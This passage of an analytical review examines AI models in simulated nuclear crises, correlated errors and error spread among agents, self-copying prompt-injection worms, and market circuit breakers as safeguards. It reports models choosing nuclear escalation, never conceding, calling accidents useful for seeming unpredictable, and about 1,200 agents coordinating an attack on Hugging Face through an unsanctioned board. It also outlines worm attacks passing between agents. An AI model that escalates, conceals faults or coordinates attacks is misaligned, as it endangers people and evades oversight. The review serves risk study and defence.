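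Two studies from 2024 started this line of work. Rivera and colleagues had AI players run eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions each time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models they tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues put 107 national-security experts and several models through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

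### Nuclear crises between AI models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated much longer crises. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The games averaged about 16 turns each, for a total of 329.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's current choice. They chose from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a severity score but showed the models only written descriptions.

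The side that chose the more severe action gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in severity was larger. A five-point lead won the game.

Payne also added random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The program reported the accident to that model but showed its rival only the resulting action.

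In 95% of the games, both sides at least announced that they were considering nuclear weapons. Payne also reports that 95% of games reached the level of a limited nuclear strike or higher. The second figure may include games in which a side only made threats, because his scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. No model picked any of them in about 650 choices, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model picked, 45 times in all, was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

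Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which Payne had told the players that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate". In the other two cases, the program's accident rule turned a less severe choice by GPT-5.2 into an all-out attack. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, which means preparing an all-out strike and giving the enemy a last chance. In the other, it had chosen several smaller nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

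GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but it did choose actions that an accident could escalate to that level. An accident added at most three steps, and the smaller strikes it chose were three steps from the top of the scale, so no accident could have turned a milder action into full nuclear war. Accidents also become likely when a side stays at the nuclear level for long. At a 10% chance per turn, the chance of at least one accident is 65% over ten turns. Accidents occurred in 18 of Payne's 21 games.

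GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it lost every match against the other models and reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in only 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and reached that level in every game. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have called it cautious.

A simple explanation is that whoever held more territory on the last turn of a deadline game won, so a nuclear strike on that turn gained ground and left the rival no turn to respond. Real leaders don't have a last turn. Payne also acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios. These included the two most desperate, a feared first strike and an attempt to overthrow the government, so some of the change in GPT-5.2 may have come from the scenarios rather than the deadlines.

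### One decision, asked many times

Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank CSIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI planning tools to the US military, tested eight models. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about whether to escalate a crisis. The team varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure, such as a warning that the state's survival was at risk. This produced 9,514 different questions. Each model answered every question five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

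In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force. The combined share of answers recommending the two nuclear options ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

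The models were less consistent than these averages suggest. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation questions. This is a strict test, since a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give five matching answers on only 44% of questions. But some disagreements were large. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11%, its answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option.

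A commander who asked an inconsistent model only once would not know whether the reply was its usual one. But consistency would not make the advice safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models and recommended no escalation more often than any other, but it also recommended nuclear use more often than the others did, in 1.9% of its answers.

The answers also varied with the country being advised. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. This difference may reflect states' different nuclear policies rather than bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and it had the second-highest rate, at 20%. The extra sentences about survival and nuclear strikes had a smaller effect, raising the rate by at most eight percentage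 points.

### Why the results differ

The two figures, 95% of games and 8% to 23% of answers, are closer than they look because the first counts whole games and the second counts single decisions. If a model chose a nuclear threat or strike 15% of the time, near the middle of the benchmark's range, the probability that it would do so at least once in an average game of 16 turns would be 1 − 0.85¹⁶, or about 93%. If the two sides' choices were independent, both would do so in about 86% of games. A modest rate per decision is therefore enough to produce nuclear threats in most long crises.

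The same arithmetic does not explain the difference in nuclear use. At a rate of 2% per choice, at least one side would use nuclear weapons in about 48% of games, and most models in the benchmark were well below 2%. Even if some of the 95% of games in Payne's count involved only threats, nuclear use was probably more common in his games than the benchmark's rates would produce. Differences in design could account for this.

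| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | League and Dawson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions in each crisis | About 16 a side | 1 | Several a side |
| How the model answers | Picks from 30 actions | Picks from 5 actions | Writes its own move |
| What the model is told to achieve | Depends on the scenario; territory decides the winner | Nothing specific | Nothing at first, then a goal for one side |
| Reward for escalating | More territory | None | None stated |

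The reward is probably the most important difference between Payne's games and real crises. In the games, one side's gain was always the other's loss, and the side that took the milder action lost ground. The two sides could not trade concessions, so it is not surprising that no model offered one. A real government might accept a small loss to avoid a war that would ruin both countries. Payne's rules counted the result as mutual destruction only if both sides chose full nuclear war on the same turn.

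In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, both played by AI. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again. In the third version, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear attacks.

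The players wrote their own moves in all three versions, so a model can start a nuclear war without a menu of nuclear options, though a menu might make nuclear war more likely. League and Dawson played each version only a few times and say they cannot tell how much the goal and the free choice of moves each contributed to the difference from Payne's results.

League and Dawson also discuss a rival explanation by Panda and Reddie, two nuclear-policy analysts, who blame the text that models learn from, which contains a great deal about threats and deterrence and much less about how crises cool down. Both explanations could be true, since a model might know many ways to escalate and use them only when it has something to win. League and Dawson propose a test that would take a few hundred runs, using one model and one scenario and varying only whether the players have a set goal and whether they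 choose from a menu.

Fixed answer options also limit what researchers can find. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. All 14 arms-control answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions, whereas the original options were only to cooperate or refuse. Most of the alternatives that models proposed were close to an existing option, however, and only one of the 40 across all subjects included anything nuclear. This suggests that the original options concealed some bargaining but no preference for nuclear war.

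*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese than in English. An army that tested a model in one language and used it in another could therefore get different advice from what it saw in testing.

League and Dawson point out that each copy of a model has the same biases, so even a thousand runs can measure the wrong thing very precisely. In their games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. A model that plays out a Cold War crisis may likewise be drawing on the many books about such crises.

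The results also go out of date quickly. Newer versions have replaced all three models Payne tested, and Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the exact versions they used. None of the models' answers had real consequences. A model that recommends a nuclear strike in a story about "State Alpha" might answer differently inside a military system with live data, special instructions and restrictions on what it may suggest. Nobody outside such a programme can say whether it would be more or less cautious.

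### People who take advice from machines

When people make the final decision, a model's bad recommendation does harm only if someone accepts it. Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people accept bad advice in a 2024 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person tried to identify a possible military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People showed automation bias if they dropped a correct answer because the algorithm gave a wrong one, and algorithm aversion, the opposite error, if they rejected the algorithm's correct advice.

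People's trust in AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to reject the advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, or trusting machines too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore worsen an operator's judgement if it raises their confidence more than their understanding.

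Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. The cadets were less prone to both errors than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. There had been reasons to expect them to do worse, since armies prize speed and the cadets might expect machines to be more accurate than people. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI.

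This is encouraging, but the test put little pressure on the cadets. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, they earned a small amount of course credit for completing it, and they were in no danger. Fewer than half of those invited finished it, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. The difference also may not be due to training, because West Point selects its students. The Patriot crews of 2003 were trained soldiers too, and they accepted false identifications when they had about a minute to decide.

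Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its operator catches half of the errors, so 5% get through. An improved system is wrong in only 1% of cases, but the operator has stopped checking carefully and catches one error in ten, so 0.9% get through. Fewer errors get through overall, but if a shared flaw or an attacker suddenly makes the improved system wrong much more often, the operator will miss most of the new errors too.

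The way an AI system presents its advice can improve or worsen people's judgment. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study of trust in military AI in which features that explained a recommendation made people less likely to reject it out of hand and more thoughtful in judging it. Chatbots may have the opposite effect because they tend to agree with their users. In a Princeton experiment described in Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots; it’s worse human judgement* (2026), talking to a popular chatbot made people more confident but no more accurate. A commander who already suspects an attack could become more certain of it after such a conversation, without any new evidence.

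### Two automated sides

Payne's games are the closest thing to a test of how two automated rivals would affect each other. He ran one scenario, about a state whose allies are watching to see whether it will back down, with three different pairs of models:

- Claude against Gemini escalated quickly and reached a threat to destroy cities. The game lasted 16 turns.
- GPT-5.2 against Claude reached a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland. The game lasted 19 turns.
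- GPT-5.2 against a copy of itself went no further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The game ran to the limit of 40 turns.

One game per pair is very little evidence, especially since a model can answer the same question differently. But the pattern suggests that testing each side's model alone would not be enough. GPT-5.2 was restrained in both of its games, and the one against Claude still became a nuclear conflict. In the simple model of replies, by contrast, one side's restraint can be enough to end an exchange. Payne's rules rewarded the side that escalated, and in their written reasoning, opponents came to treat GPT-5.2's restraint as an opportunity.

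Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent chose a milder action on only about a quarter of the following turns. Models also predicted a rival's behaviour from earlier turns, which worked until a deadline approached. In one 12-turn game, Claude was one point from winning on the eleventh turn and, in its reasoning, interpreted an empty nuclear threat by GPT-5.2 as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities and won.

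After an accident, the program prompted models to consider telling their rival that the action had been unintended, but none did. Some models' reasoning described the accident as useful because it made them look unpredictable. The rival treated the action as deliberate, so a single fault could provoke a real reply, much as in the argument about flash war.

Payne compares this to a well-known human error, explaining other people's actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. However, his design encouraged the error. After each turn, the program showed both players whether the rival's action had matched its announcement. It labelled a large gap as a major escalation beyond the stated intention, whether the cause was an accident or a lie, and kept the worst gaps on display for many turns. It would be easy to test whether players might have responded differently if they had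 seen a possible explanation next to the label, such as "this may have been a malfunction".

Drinkall's simulations suggest that a long exchange can also change what a model will do. He ran 90 crises with three older models and scored how much harm to civilians the models accepted in the actions they chose. All three sometimes attacked civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. The average score rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A test that stopped after the first few turns would have missed much of this increase. It is unclear whether the scores rose because the models were responding to each other or would also have risen against a passive opponent.

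None of these experiments tests fighting at machine speed. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, nearly 1,200 for each choice, whereas a drone that fires back within a fraction of a second follows a rule or a small trained program. The games are better evidence about the slower escalation through decision support that Erskine and Miller describe, but even there they leave out the human leaders. Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that games between models reveal little about a nuclear conflict under human control, which is still the more likely kind.

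*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame of a confrontation between China and the United States and its allies, in which people commanded forces that included many autonomous systems. To signal resolve, the players changed how much freedom they gave their machines, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. This supports the flash-war argument, but it was a single game. The players also had to imagine how the machines would behave, so their expectations about automation could have shaped the result.

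The other, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, describes crisis games held in early 2023 for people with at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers varied what the players knew about how far a rival power had built AI into its decisions. This design can separate the effect of facing an automated rival from that of the crisis itself, which RAND's single game could not do. However, no working AI system made the rival's moves, so the games test how people respond to the idea of such a rival.

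No experiment has yet combined these designs. In such an experiment, teams of experienced officers would play against each other in the same crisis, some with AI advisers and some without, and the organisers would secretly give one side a false warning. They could then measure how often officers accepted a bad recommendation, how strongly the other side responded, and whether ten more minutes to decide changed either result. The experiment would be difficult to run because officers' time is scarce and each pair of teams can play a given crisis only once. Jensen and colleagues call for parts of it, including putting the questions the models answered to human experts and studying how a model's tendencies affect people's decisions.

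## Experiments on errors that spread between AI systems

The crisis games tested one or two AI models at a time. A larger failure would require many systems to go wrong, either by making the same mistakes or by passing errors from one to another. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with language models and on tasks that have little to do with military or industrial work.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

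In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that 349 models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those that 71 models gave to a second set of 14,042. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer. On average, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

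Models may agree more often than random choice would predict because many questions have one tempting wrong answer, which people might choose too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this in tests of 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they estimated the expected agreement from the wrong answers that the other 36 models gave to the same questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar pairs still scored 0.17 and the least similar 0.09. The score also rises when two models tend to fail on the same questions, so it does not measure only a shared tendency to choose the same wrong answer.

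Tempting wrong answers therefore probably explain a good part of the agreement that Kim and colleagues found. A group of AI reviewers would all approve the same wrong answer whatever the reason for their agreement, but the reason affects the remedy. Replacing one reviewer with a different model helps only with mistakes that come from the models, not with questions that mislead nearly all of them.

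Models from different suppliers can also fail in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by 7 percentage points in the first set of questions and 2 in the second. Accuracy mattered more in the second set, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. This may be partly because accurate models fail mainly on trick questions and questions with a faulty answer key. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Tieman and Markou judged similarity by patterns in the models' writing instead of by developer, and this predicted shared failures on all ten sets. They have not tested whether a group of dissimilar models is more reliable.

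A simple formula gives the value of extra opinions when people average several numerical estimates:

independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. At that correlation, thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and adding more answers would not raise that above 1.7. Errors were no more alike between models from the same family than between other models. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the correlation.

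Larger models show the same pattern in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts. Some of this correlation may be unavoidable, since an event nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

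A majority vote among AI models can also be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best model was right on 91%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer on 98% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. The models' confidence may not reveal shared errors either. In a small test on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were confident in the wrong answers they shared, though not every comparison was statistically significant.

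### Whether an error passes from one agent to the next

Errors also spread more easily between AI systems that share weaknesses. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model is more likely to accept another's mistake if the mistake resembles one it would make itself. An AI checker that is similar to the system it checks is therefore more likely to miss that system's errors.

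Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false statement in groups of agents that ran on six widely used software frameworks. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice about a data source, placed in the first agent's permanent instructions. The agents worked in a chain, where each handed its work to the next; a star, where one coordinator dealt with all the others; or a mesh, where every agent read all the others' messages. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the false statement, even in groups where one agent was assigned to review the work.

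Xie and colleagues fitted a spreading model to these runs. The estimated chance that a false statement crossed a link between agents in one round ranged from 37% in a mesh to 92% in a chain. The chance that an agent dropped the statement was at most 2.5% a round, so even a slow spread eventually reaches nearly every agent.

Agents have good reason to trust their permanent instructions, so this test partly measured obedience. When Xie and colleagues instead put a false claim into an ordinary message, it almost never reached the final result. When they made the claim look credible, it reached the final result in at least 77% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. An accidental error may therefore spread further if it looks routine than if it looks odd.

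How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two star-shaped groups, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16%. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found a similar advantage for groups with a supervisor, using older models. One faulty agent lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points in those groups, compared with 10.5 in groups of equals and 23.7 in chains. A supervisor that receives several versions of the same answer can reject the odd one out, but this doesn't protect the group when the supervisor itself is wrong.

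*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) repeats a more dramatic estimate, that agents working separately multiply errors by 17.2 and centrally coordinated agents multiply them by 4.4. This estimate should carry little weight, because *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) analysed 260 set-ups and found no clear relationship between error amplification and group performance once other factors were included.

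Better models will not necessarily correct each other's errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached near-total agreement and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that a capable model argues more persuasively, so other models are more likely to defer to it.

### What a checking agent can stop

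*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) followed 346 planted errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. In one example, a false cost figure for Boeing becomes a percentage increase, then a sentence about rising costs, and the reviewing agent approves the result. The reviewer had no source documents, so it could only check whether the report was internally consistent. Without any other check, 61% of the errors remained at the end of the chain.

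Singh and Pawar then added a program that compared the figures with reference data. 58% of the errors survived when it ran only at the end, compared with 16% when it ran at every handoff. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the tool. Their comparison overstates the effect of timing, because no agent came after the final check to correct the errors it flagged. A separate test gives better evidence for early checking. GPT-4o looked for the errors without reference data and found 72% of them immediately after the first stage, but only 51% in the finished reports.

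Repeating the same check added very little. The program caught 75.4% of the errors at the first handoff and 76.9% across all three handoffs combined. The later copies had a harder task, because the numbers had already been turned into prose, but they also missed the same kinds of errors as the first copy, such as those in figures written in an unexpected format.

Xie and colleagues compared several safeguards, including one of their own that splits each message into claims and checks them before the next agent reads the message.

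| Safeguard | Final result free of the error | Free of the error and usable |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own work | 32% | 32% |
| Rules on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% |
| Filter on whole messages | 79% | 11% |
| Claim checking, fastest setting | 89% | 88% |
| Claim checking, strictest setting | 94% | 93% |

The second and third safeguards often kept the error out only by stopping the work. That may be acceptable for a financial report, but a grid operator or an air-defence crew still needs an answer. Claim checking did much better, but Xie and colleagues also built the collection of facts it consulted. An organisation without such a collection could expect worse results. The strictest setting took 218 seconds for each usable result, compared with 92 when agents reviewed their own work. An organisation that delegated decisions to AI for speed might not accept that delay.

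The safeguard had to block errors as well as detect them to be effective. When Xie and colleagues tested the strictest version with blocking turned off, only 3% of final results were free of the error, about the same as with no safeguard.

### Whether an instruction can copy itself

A false statement spreads because agents find it useful or believable, whereas a worm-like instruction tells each agent to pass it on. Two demonstrations in 2024 showed that such instructions can spread. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II, named after the 1988 worm, with the first worm-like spread through AI applications, and Prompt Infection with spread between agents in the same group.

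Newer tests use more realistic software. *AgentWorm* reports that its attack succeeded 63% of the time across five AI models, with the attacker's instruction passing from one agent to the next through several agents. The attack also worked on a second agent framework. Filtering the agents' actions blocked some of the harmful effects, but every model could still be attacked through shared add-ons.

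Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on a live network of more than 100 agents that had been exchanging messages for weeks. One malicious message travelled from agent to agent, collected private data at each step and drew in agents that had no part in the original exchange. The network already limited how often agents could post and restricted those with bad reputations. The paper also reports early signs that some networks grow more resistant to such attacks.

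AI systems that are safe in a simpler setting may not be safe in a network. Microsoft Research found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to malicious instructions in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 struggled in the larger network. Because the models were different, these results do not show how much of the difference came from the network.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding weaknesses, had discovered self-copying instructions in simulated groups of agents. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist such instructions. The discovery makes the history of computer worms less reassuring, because a person had to design each of those worms and a program can now do part of that work.

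Commercial products are vulnerable too. In *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, Joos (2026) reports that a researcher demonstrated a self-copying instruction in Microsoft's Copilot assistant for Word. Two attempted repairs failed, and the flaw was still open after 144 days. Each copy required a person to reuse an affected document, which would limit how fast the instruction spread.

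Defences have to be very good to stop such an instruction completely. Suppose each affected agent contacts 20 others before someone isolates it, and 63% of them act on the instruction. The spread ratio is then 12.6. A filter that cuts acceptance to 10% lowers the ratio to 2, so the instruction still spreads. Acceptance would have to fall below 5%, or each agent would have to contact fewer others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) argues that no patch can remove the weakness entirely, because following instructions is what makes agents useful. It cites tests in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

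Agents can also influence each other without self-copying text. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, where agents coordinated a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How far the tests resemble grids and armies

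These experiments are most relevant to the staff work around weapons and power stations. In a headquarters, a sensor reading may become an estimate, then a line in a summary, then a sentence in the commander's briefing. If AI agents did each step, the chain would be much like Singh and Pawar's, and the commander, like their reviewer, would have a coherent report but no original data. A control room that used agents to summarise fault reports would have the same problem.

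The experiments provide much less evidence about equipment. A protective relay does not interpret text, so a false sentence or hidden instruction cannot mislead it. Blackouts spread through physical changes in the grid, which none of these groups of agents had to deal with. The tests could therefore underestimate the danger, because a wrong switching order can overload equipment that no agent mentioned, or overestimate it, because a meter reading can expose a false claim that would persist indefinitely if agents only exchanged text.

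Singh and Pawar's chain also had only four agents, and even Microsoft's network was small compared with the number of devices and people in a national grid. An error that reaches every agent in a small group might die out in a large organisation if departments seldom exchange messages, or spread further if they all rely on one coordinating agent. Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, their results estimate how far an error spreads once it exists, but not how often errors arise.

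Rival armies do not normally send instructions to each other's software, so a self-copying message would have no ordinary route between them. An enemy could still try to plant one in documents or intercepted messages that the other side's AI agents read. Allied forces are more exposed because they share reports and sometimes software.

AI systems in different armies can make the same mistakes even if nothing connects the armies, but researchers have measured shared mistakes mainly on exam questions, estimates and forecasts. Those measurements do not show how often two targeting programs trained on different sensor data would mistake the same bus for a missile launcher.

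## Engineering safeguards

Engineers already use six main safeguards against failures that spread or that disable many systems at once. None can prevent every initial fault, so each works mainly on a later step on the path to catastrophe.

| Safeguard | Step it mainly blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Failed intervention | Useful activity stops too |
| Separation | Spread from one system to the next | Less help from neighbours |
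| Staged release | Spread of a faulty update | Slower upgrades and repairs |
| Diversity | Spread through a shared weakness | Several systems to build and maintain |
| Limited authority | Large-scale harm | Slower or weaker automation |
| Manual fallback | Failed recovery | Staff, drills and idle equipment |

### Pauses in share trading

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost more than a fifth of its value in one day. The exchanges have struggled to find the right limit. The first halt came in October 1997, after a fall of only 4.5%. Prices kept falling when trading resumed, and a second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the lowest limit to 10%, so the 9% fall of May 2010 did not trigger a halt. Under the present rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close stops all share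 trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

After 2010, regulators also added limits for individual shares. The LULD ("limit up/limit down") Plan sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most shares in large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share averaging $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. The SEC phased in these limits from April 2013, and in August 2026 it approved temporary price bands for overnight trading.

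The market-wide rule had its main test in March 2020, when fear of Covid-19 triggered it on four days. American exchanges, advised by trading firms, reviewed those days in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time, but the main futures exchange halted trading manually after hearing the news on a conference call. It was about a minute late, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in that time.

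The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, since prices became steadier after trading resumed. But the group was judging its own members' rule, and prices might have steadied without a halt.

Researchers have the same difficulty with single shares, because a pause happens only when a price is already moving sharply. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided this problem by studying Tokyo, where the exchange sets its limits in yen. If the limit is 30 yen for all shares priced from 1,000 to 1,500 yen, a 1,000-yen share pauses after a 3% move and a 1,500-yen share after a 2% move. The same shock can therefore pause one share and not the other for reasons unrelated to the companies. Using this difference, they found that pauses made prices steadier afterwards, because traders used the time to place orders in the opposite direction to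 the price move.

*How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found the reverse on the American exchange Nasdaq, where pauses increased volatility once trading resumed. The study compared pauses with similar price moves from before the rule existed, and Kasahara and Yamada suspect that other market changes between the two periods affected the result. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) used European data from 2016 and found steadier prices after a halt but a wider gap between buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive.

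For cascades, it matters more whether a pause in one share protects the others. Brugler and Linton, two Cambridge economists, found that it does in a falling market, though it may not improve trading in the paused share itself. In a rising market, they found the opposite effect. The Tokyo results are less encouraging because most of those pauses came at the morning opening, before any cascade could develop, and they helped less with volatile, falling shares during broad downturns.

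### The rush to sell before a halt

A known limit can also change behaviour before it is reached. Investors who expect a trading halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled how traders behave as a market nears a halt and tested the model on S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020. Trading and price volatility increased as the market approached a halt, most sharply just before the limit. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that China's new 5% limit halted trading on two of its first four days in January 2016, and that the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to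 news and contributed to volatility.

Evidence from March 2020 suggests that the magnet effect did not occur. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, noting that prices kept falling past 7% and settled at levels unrelated to any limit. That argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt.

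The two sides may partly be describing different limits. Chen advises setting a wider limit where prices normally move more, because a tight one interrupts ordinary trading and triggers the rush to sell more often. He also thinks regulators should look for direct signs that a market has stopped working, because a large fall may just reflect bad news. A halt can do little about bad news, as South Korea shows. On 29 July 2026 its main index fell more than 8% as investors lost faith in AI spending, and trading stopped for 20 minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). That was the eighth halt of the year. The ninth followed on 15 October, partly because of similar doubts about AI, according to Infostart's *A brutális zuhanás miatt leállították a tőzsdét Szöulban* (2026).

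### A pause for military AI

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes a similar pause for armed forces. An "escalation metric" would combine measures such as the number of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If it rose too fast, every autonomous weapon and AI decision-support system on all sides would stop or scale back attacks for a time. Sensors would keep working so that commanders could see what was happening. A treaty would require all states to build the mechanism into these systems.

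The essay concedes Scharre's point that no authority can halt both sides of a battle, so a side that pauses alone is exposed. Suppose two swarms of 100 drones are fighting, and each drone destroys an enemy drone every 100 seconds on average. If one side holds its fire for 30 seconds, it loses about 30 drones and the other side loses none. An aggressor could also take what it wants while staying just below the limit. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law replies that the metric could count subtler forms of aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. It also argues that losing a skirmish is better than starting a larger war, though a government may disagree if the skirmish decides who holds a border town.

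An exchange knows its own prices exactly, but each army would have to estimate the metric from its own sensors, which may be wrong. An enemy could also fake an escalation to make the other side's weapons pause. The magnet effect might also appear in war, since a commander who expected a pause would have a reason to fire first.

Limiting the size of each reply would leave a state less exposed than stopping replies altogether, because it could keep defending itself. In the simple model of replies, suppose both sides answer every attack with 1.2 times its force. If one side instead caps its replies at half the force it receives, each full round is 0.6 times the size of the last, and after five rounds the exchange has shrunk to about 8% of its original scale. The cap works only if the enemy is reacting to the attacks it receives; a planned invasion would continue regardless.

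No army is known to have tested either version against a live opponent. The essay suggests that the Pentagon start with simulations, which could at least show how often a proposed metric would stop an accidental clash and how much ground an army using it would lose to a deliberate attack.

### Separation

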